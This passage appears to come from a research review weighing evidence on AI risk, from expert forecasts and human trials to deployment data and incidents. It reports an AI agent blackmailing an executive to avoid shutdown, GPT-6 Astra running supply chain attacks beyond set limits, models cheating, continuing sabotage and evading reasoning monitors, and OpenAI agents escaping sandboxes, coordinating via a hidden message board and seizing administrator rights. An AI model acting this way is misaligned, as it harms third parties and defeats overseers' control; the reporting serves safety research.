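The way participants were selected affected all of these results. The Institute chose its 22 participants in 2023 because they disagreed, so the gap between them does not show how divided experts are in general. Saeri's team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and only a fifth took part. Others volunteered without being invited, and they may be more worried than most. Europeans and North Americans made up 79 per cent of the sample.

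The people most exposed to a harm may not be among the experts. Saeri's panel judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable groups, but the researchers had recruited its members for their knowledge of AI risk. Experts who were not smallholders also disagreed about agriculture. The panel placed it among the less vulnerable sectors because farms use relatively little AI so far, while the food expert in the German interviews, who was thinking of smallholders in poorer countries, saw large risks in it.

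Even a representative group would leave the meaning of a probability unclear. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, Lohn divides a judgement into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance, which together make up 100 per cent. The probability is then

P = C / (C + N)

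An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent might have 25 per cent certainty of catastrophe, 75 per cent certainty of none, and no ignorance. The same answer could mean 0.1 per cent certainty of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certainty of none, and 99.6 per cent ignorance. The sceptics of 2023 might even have had the same certainty of catastrophe as the concerned group. If both had 0.05 per cent certainty of catastrophe, the probability would be 0.1 per cent for a group with 49.95 per cent certainty of none, and 25 per cent for a group with 0.15 per cent. Lohn thinks the groups' comments suggest that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would show how much.

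Agreement between experts adds evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose two experts each admit to 70 per cent ignorance, and one is 4.5 per cent certain of catastrophe and the other 6 per cent. If their evidence is independent, one standard method combines these figures into 7.8 per cent, which is higher than either. If both have read the same articles, Lohn uses a method closer to averaging and gets 5.2 per cent.

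The second case is common in this field. The German interview study repeats arguments from Galaz and colleagues, so the two are closer to one line of evidence than to two. Members of a Delphi panel see one another's answers, which corrects misunderstandings but also makes their final answers less independent. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thought this was probably reasonable, because when people one trusts change their minds, it suggests that they have learned something new. But if group members all watch one another, a single piece of news can change the views of the whole group, and the change can look like many separate judgements.

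Most of the questions from 2023 will have answers in 2030, showing whose short-term forecasts were better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much those results should change anyone's views about 2100. A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI can do in 2030 could still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

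## Experiments on AI models and on the people who use them

Researchers can already test some of the claims in both accounts. Those worried about misaligned agents put an AI model in a simulated workplace and record whether it does something harmful or forbidden. Those worried about dependence and lost skills give some people a chatbot, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups. The two kinds of experiment come from separate fields whose researchers rarely cite each other.

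### Simulated misconduct

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a test set in a fictional company. An AI agent with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In some runs the agent tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had deliberately left the agent few other options, so the test is evidence that a model can choose blackmail, but it does not show how often an ordinary office assistant would.

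On 28 September 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet public. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and set limits on which systems it could touch. It then counted how often the model went beyond those limits and completed a supply chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed these attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did.

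AISI has also looked for less dramatic misconduct. In July 2026 it reported how often five models tried to take forbidden shortcuts in security exercises that required them to find hidden strings of text. All five did, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates. In April, AISI had published a test of whether models that took over work with sabotage already under way would continue the sabotage.

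| Model | Completed a supply chain attack | Cheated in exercises | Continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 14.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 11.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 12.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 9.1% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 7.8% | 7% |

The models rank differently from test to test, so good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack but cheated in more than a tenth of its exercises. Claude Mythos Preview cheated least often of the five but continued sabotage more often than the other Claude models.

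Some of Astra's attacks may have come from confusion about the rules. The model often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked for permission. Ambiguity cannot explain all of the attacks, because Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

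### Models that recognise a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. Astra may have detected signs that its surroundings were artificial. These could have led it to behave better, by suggesting that it was being watched, or worse, by suggesting that its actions had no real consequences.

Suppose Astra recognised the simulation in half of its runs. Its overall attack rate of 29.2 per cent would then be consistent with any rate from zero to 58.4 per cent in the runs it took to be real. For example, it could have attacked in 50 per cent of the runs it recognised as simulated and 8.4 per cent of the others, or the reverse.

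Better simulations can narrow this range. In a study of models from 2025, AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company. The models considered that they might be in a test much less often than they did in the standard framework that AISI had adapted. When AISI asked them to tell its simulations from real work, they did little better than chance.

That result may not last, because newer models notice more. In September 2026 OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to expand on what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Researchers can see this reasoning only if the model writes it down. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could, when instructed to, evade the monitors that read their reasoning. The company has not seen them hide messages inside unrelated text.

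AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. In another AISI test, agents with a live internet connection acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

### From a test result to a rate in use

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order to AISI's, with Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports that one simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. In one flagged case Astra read workplace messages using a login it had found, and in another it changed a script to get round a safeguard.

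Both rankings could be right. OpenAI's figure is an average over many tasks, most of which presumably offered little reason to misbehave, while AISI used information from earlier incidents to build a situation in which misbehaviour was likely. The rate of attacks in real use would be

rate in use = share of tasks that offer the temptation × share of those in which the model gives in

AISI measured something like the second share. If one real task in 10,000 resembled its simulation, and Astra behaved as it did there, about one task in 34,000 would end in an attack. A company whose agents did a million tasks a day would cause about 29 attacks a day. If only one task in a billion resembled the simulation, the company would cause one attack in about nine years. The filters that AISI switched off would reduce both rates by an unknown amount.

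Tests built from past incidents also miss new kinds of failure. AISI calls finding these failures "urgent and open", and OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. This gap is a problem for the sudden-catastrophe account because its main concern is a failure with no precedent on which to base a test.

### Pupils and programmers

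Experiments on people can usually provide better evidence about cause, because participants are randomly assigned to use the AI or not. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered some 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had a program that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a tutor program that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave pupils hints instead of answers.

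KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than the textbook group, and those with the tutor solved 127 per cent more. On a later test without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse than the textbook group, equivalent to a drop from 60 marks to about 50. The tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

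Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Withholding answers removed most of the harm. The tutor group did much better in practice, but its test scores did not rise. A school that judged the programs by practice scores would have concluded that both succeeded.

The pupils' marks without a chatbot matter because the slow-degradation account is mainly about what happens when the chatbot is unavailable or wrong, which is what the test measured. The marks wouldn't matter if pupils always had a chatbot and it was always correct.

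Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment on 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant finished slightly faster on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as a gap of 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent.

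The gap between the groups was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores (Cohen's *d* = 0.738). If scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77 per cent of those with it. With only 26 people in each group, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 (small) to 1.3 (very large).

The programmers without AI made more errors, a median of three compared with one for those using AI, and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this taught them the concepts, and the gap in quiz scores between the two groups was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six patterns of use. People in three of these groups, who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent on the quiz. People who left the coding or debugging to the assistant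 averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes on average, slightly longer than the 19.5 minutes taken by the four who delegated everything.

This suggests that some ways of working can protect learning, as the tutor's hints did for the pupils, and take little extra time. But the evidence is weaker than Bastani's, because the programmers chose their own patterns. Curious people may be more likely to ask for explanations and to do well in quizzes, and the group with the highest average had only two members. Shen and Tamkin also did not compare the assistant with help from a colleague, which might reduce learning just as much.

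Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies accidentally produced a more troubling result. In the first, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. The researchers had to change platforms and record screens. If reliance keeps growing, it may become hard to recruit people willing to work without AI even for an hour.

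Both trials concern people learning something new. Researchers have also studied doctors who perform colonoscopies to see whether experts lose skills they already have.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Evidence on loneliness is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (any topic, personal topics or impersonal topics).

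People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, but the participants chose how long to talk. Daily use averaged just over five minutes and ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. That only partly solves the problem Li and colleagues raised, because isolation that grew during the month could have led people to talk more.

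The differences between randomly assigned groups were tiny. People who used the voice chatbots were less lonely than those who used text by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of the typical spread between participants. This advantage faded among heavy users. The comparison is also not purely random, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent talking, and people talked longer with the voice chatbots. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones, so no version of the chatbot was clearly the safest.

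Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so these changes could reflect holidays or the season. Other trials have included a comparison group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, some participants played word games instead of talking to a companion chatbot.

In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on four of seven days they were clearly less lonely than a comparison group without one. Even so, each conversation could comfort someone while the habit slowly displaced their friends. Testing this would require assigning people to different amounts of use for much longer than a month.

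### Persuasion by AI and by experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, studied persuasion, which could play a part in either account, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, an AI system or a human tried to change someone's mind by text message. Three of the experiments were about British policy. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

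| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

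The AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were hardly more likely to feel deceived when more of the claims were false.

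Persuasion is not harmful in itself. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money for the charity's cause increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Limiting the AI's speed would remove its advantage in a single conversation, but a campaign could still run a million slow chatbots at once, far more than the number of debaters it could hire.

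Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These experiments measured single conversations, so they don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which is what matters for the slow-degradation account. They also provide little evidence about misaligned agents, because the AI systems argued for positions that the researchers had given them. But they make it more plausible that an agent with its own aims could talk people into helping it.

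### Effects beyond the individual user

Both research traditions bear on how people supervise AI. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. People therefore have to catch some of it by examining the work, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in finding faults. If an agent cheated in 10 per cent of its tasks, a reviewer who understood the software and caught 80 per cent of the cases would miss cheating in 2 per cent of tasks. A reviewer who learned the software by delegating to AI and caught 60 per cent would miss it in 4 per cent, so undetected cheating would double without any change in the agent. Testing whether this happens would require an experiment that varies both the agent's behaviour and the reviewer's training.

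Larger institutions are harder to study in this way. Kasirzadeh's fragile society and Kulveit's displaced citizens result from many people and organisations changing together. A trial that assigns AI to individuals compares users with non-users in the same society, so it misses any harm that falls on both. Suppose a researcher gives the farm advice service to a random half of the farms in the valley. The agronomists lose customers and leave. When a pest arrives, nobody can identify it, and every farm loses a fifth of its harvest. The researcher finds equal losses in both halves and reports that the service did no damage.

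The existing trial that comes closest to testing an institution is about teachers. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft study by Alp Sungu, who also worked on the trial with pupils, and colleagues, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025, according to FutureEd. In this trial the teachers use the AI, but the pupils may be harmed by it. Sungu thinks teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, so that the materials are not good enough. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers one term in one company's schools.

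To detect the valley's loss, a researcher would need to give the service to some valleys, withhold it from others, and wait for a pest, which could take 15 years. Bastani's trial ended less than three years ago, and the chatbot it tested is already several generations old.

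## What data from deployed AI show

Most trials of AI so far have lasted between an hour and a school term, in situations that the researchers arranged. Chat logs, hospital records and payroll data cover ordinary life and far more people. But those people weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so these records are weaker evidence about what AI causes.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often talking to an AI disempowers people. Claude.ai is the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. A transcript shows only a small part of someone's life, so they studied what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that they hold false beliefs about the world, make value judgements that don't reflect their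 own values, or act against those values.

Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, although endangered species live there. It might lead her to put economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or, short of time, she might send a public comment that the assistant wrote without noticing that it misstates her opinion.

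Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, meaning features of a conversation that make one of these outcomes possible. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which does harm only if the doctor fails to act in the patient's interest. They rated each conversation's potential from none to severe. For distorted beliefs, the potential is mild if an assistant leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The last column of the table counts conversations with signs that the distortion really happened, such as a user regretting a message they sent. The rates come from the paper and Anthropic's summary.

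| What the AI may distort | Example of severe potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

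Signs of actual distortion appeared in about 10% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and in about 2% of those with the same level of potential for distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following the AI's advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for technical help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. To check its ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time.

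That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but it is a weak check on rare events. The rate of 1 in 1,300 comes from about 1,140 conversations that the model labelled as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, out of the 110,233 it rated. If it wrongly applied that label to one conversation in 200, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, nearly half. A check of 50 conversations would probably miss an error that rare. In a separate test, the first model made the opposite mistake, throwing out about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

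The content of the conversations is easier to interpret than their exact number. Users' beliefs became distorted mostly because the AI agreed too readily, for instance by telling users that ordinary coincidences proved someone was stalking them. In cases involving users' actions, the AI most often wrote a complete script. Some users asked it for every line of their romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later wrote that "it wasn't me". In almost all cases, users had asked for this help, and few argued with the answers.

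These conversations fit the slow-degradation account better than the sudden-catastrophe account. The harm came from an assistant giving people what they asked for, though the analysis didn't cover assistants that steer people towards a goal of their own. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (about 9.5 per cent in a chart in Anthropic's summary), compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

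Even at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs, or 2.3 million in a 30-day month. Those could involve 2.3 million people who each had one such conversation, or 77,000 people who each had one every day. The slow-degradation account is mainly concerned with the second kind of case, in which harm accumulates. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell the two apart.

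### What users approve of

Claude.ai users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. But people who had adopted a false belief, and seemed to have acted on it, still rated their conversations highly. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about the harms that users notice, but could mistake the harms they don't notice for success.

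Developers often use human ratings to build a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would like best, and then train the assistant by rewarding it for scoring well. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and those the preference model scored highest were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. So the preference model didn't correct the problem, but it also didn't make it worse, as users' thumbs ratings might have suggested it would.

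Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

The paper gives several reasons for doubting that the models caused the rise. The rise took several months, whereas a new model would probably cause a sudden jump. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people doing so may have changed by the end of the year. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles with an AI. Finally, as models improve, people have fewer simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining ratings.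 Suppose that 300 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about basic mistakes and 20 are disempowering. If better models prevent 200 of those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent, although the number of disempowering conversations is still 20.

A shift in topics explains only part of the trend. Users rated more conversations about sensitive subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, though it is poor evidence that AI is harming its users more than before.

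The study also does not independently confirm the theory of gradual disempowerment. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write the paper by Kulveit's group that introduced the theory, and the other two worked at the company whose product they were studying. The four suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment might connect, though the transcripts do not test this idea. Before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams increasingly act against their own values, important work could drift away from what humans want.

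### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres were in a trial, so the system was active on some days and not on others. Researchers could therefore measure how well doctors worked without AI after they had become used to it.

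*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. That is about six fewer patients per 100, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under two to more than ten.

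On days when the AI was running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, about three points more than on AI-free days in the same period. But the same doctors had found more adenomas without help before the AI arrived, so comparing only the AI days with the AI-free days would overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because using it made doctors in the comparison group worse at finding adenomas unaided. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

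The biggest objection is that a heavier workload may explain the lower detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine at Queen Mary University of London, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that fatigue or lack of time could be the cause. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

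The two groups of patients also differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou says could affect detection significantly. Detection fell most at the centres that had done best beforehand, as one would expect if those centres had had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, equally often before and after, so any loss in detection may have concerned less serious growths.

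*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in this study alone and calls it an early signal. In June 2026, a Norwegian team published a trial that points the other way, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The team followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of five millimetres or more.

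| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and the experienced ones did about as well with it as without it. After the AI was removed, neither group did clearly better or worse than before it was introduced. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better, and two stayed the same.

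Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear when doctors go back to working alone. If so, a hospital could recover the skill by switching the system off for a while.

The Norwegian trial's result for experienced doctors is compatible with a lasting fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one, but also with a small rise. The trial's measure excludes polyps under five millimetres, which the Polish doctors may have been missing. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Neither team randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and each studied only one product.

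### Young workers in exposed jobs

Gradual disempowerment would require AI to displace people in nearly every role. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for displacement in ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in occupations where AI could do much of the work, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

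The 19 per cent gap is a difference in growth, so it doesn't mean that AI took the jobs of a fifth of young workers. Suppose the more exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100 young workers. If the less exposed ones still have 100, the more exposed ones have 81. If the less exposed ones have grown to 125, the more exposed ones have about 101 and have not shrunk.

Brynjolfsson's team first published the pattern in August 2025, and critics soon offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a company that stops expanding may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone.

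Remote work is a stronger rival explanation, because many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work together, remote work was still linked to lower hiring of beginners, but the link with AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

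Suppose that remote work cuts the hiring of beginners by 10 per cent in jobs that people can do from home, and that AI has no effect. Suppose also that people can do 80 per cent of AI-exposed jobs from home, but only 20 per cent of other jobs. Hiring then falls by 8 per cent in exposed jobs and 2 per cent in the others, so AI seems to have reduced it by 6 percentage points. This apparent effect disappears if one compares only jobs that people can do from home, because hiring has fallen by 10 per cent in all of them.

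The timing also counts against AI as the cause. The Forked Lightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the relative decline in junior hiring began early in 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release that November. In a separate paper, reported by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

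AI could still be part of the cause. When two possible causes overlap this much, a statistical analysis tends to attribute the effect to whichever one is measured better. Lambert and Schindler could check their result against how much people actually worked from home, but for AI they relied on estimates of exposure, which show what AI could do in an occupation and not what employers use it for. The University of Warwick, where Lambert works, says the priority now is detailed data on how workplaces have adopted AI. The Stanford gap has also widened steadily since August 2025, which remote work explains less naturally because it spread several years earlier, during the pandemic. Remote work could still contribute if each new group of beginners finds fewer jobs than the last.

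The two causes may also have worked together. The Forked Lightning post argues that remote work prepared the way for AI by breaking junior office jobs into routine tasks that machines can read. If so, AI might now be taking over those tasks.

The Stanford result is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to displace people, and no evidence that it is displacing them in nearly every role. Under the slow-degradation account, the result is worrying for a different reason: today's beginners will be the experienced staff of the 2040s, and companies will need their judgement when an AI system fails. If an occupation hires a fifth fewer beginners each year than it used to, and they leave at the usual rate, it will eventually have about a fifth fewer experienced people, whether AI, remote work or interest rates caused the drop in hiring.

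### Why use is not disempowerment

Counting how many people use AI is much easier than finding out what they lose by using it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, and links them to gradual disempowerment. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Such numbers rise whenever AI spreads, whether or not anyone loses control. A pianist depends on a machine for every note, but can play music that no human voice could produce. Likewise, a programmer who lets AI write all her code may be building more of what she wants.

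Suppose two shops both tell the Census Bureau that they use AI. In the first, a clerk corrects replies that AI drafts for customers, and could write them herself. In the second, an AI system decides who gets a refund, and the clerk who passes on its decisions can neither explain nor change them. A survey of AI use would count both shops the same way. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask who sets the rules, whether the clerk can overrule the system, and what happens when it fails.

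Losing a skill is not always disempowering. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. On their definition, a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values. By that test, a doctor who misses adenomas when the AI is off has lost a skill that matters, at least as long as the doctor sometimes works without the AI.

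This definition is reasonable for judging a single conversation, but it excludes much of what the slow-degradation account is about. A sailor who depends on satellites is as empowered as ever until the signal fails, and the valley's farmers are too until their advice service closes. Transcripts of successful conversations don't show how well either would cope with the loss.

People can also lose influence without using AI. An automated system may reject the benefits claim of a man who has never used a chatbot, and he would not appear in Anthropic's data. Sharma and colleagues accept that the gradual disempowerment Kulveit's group describes could happen without much situational disempowerment. Citizens might understand the world accurately and act on their own values, but live in a society that no longer responds to what they do.

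Even records of human decisions can mislead. Suppose an official approves 990 of the 1,000 recommendations an AI system sends her each day. This could be because the system is excellent or because she has stopped reading. In an eight-hour day she has less than 29 seconds for each recommendation, which suggests she has stopped reading, but only an interview or a test with planted errors could confirm it. RAND's count of the members of a decisive coalition would still include her as a human taking part in the decision.

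## Incidents and failures read both ways

Incident reports describe harm that nobody staged for a study, usually in more detail than payroll data or chat logs. A good report can prove that a kind of failure is possible and explain how it happened, but it can't show how common the failure is. People who disagree about AI risk often find support for their own views in the same events.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

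Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models, datasets and applications. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the company, puts Hugging Face's community at more than 18 million people, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May, and OpenAI's longer technical report gives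 the dates.

On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried to get out through the internal service that supplies agents with software packages, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began to find and answer such notes, using the package service as a message board.

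| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet use at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and began repairs, which cleared the board |
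| 7–8 July | Built a new board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted its security tests |
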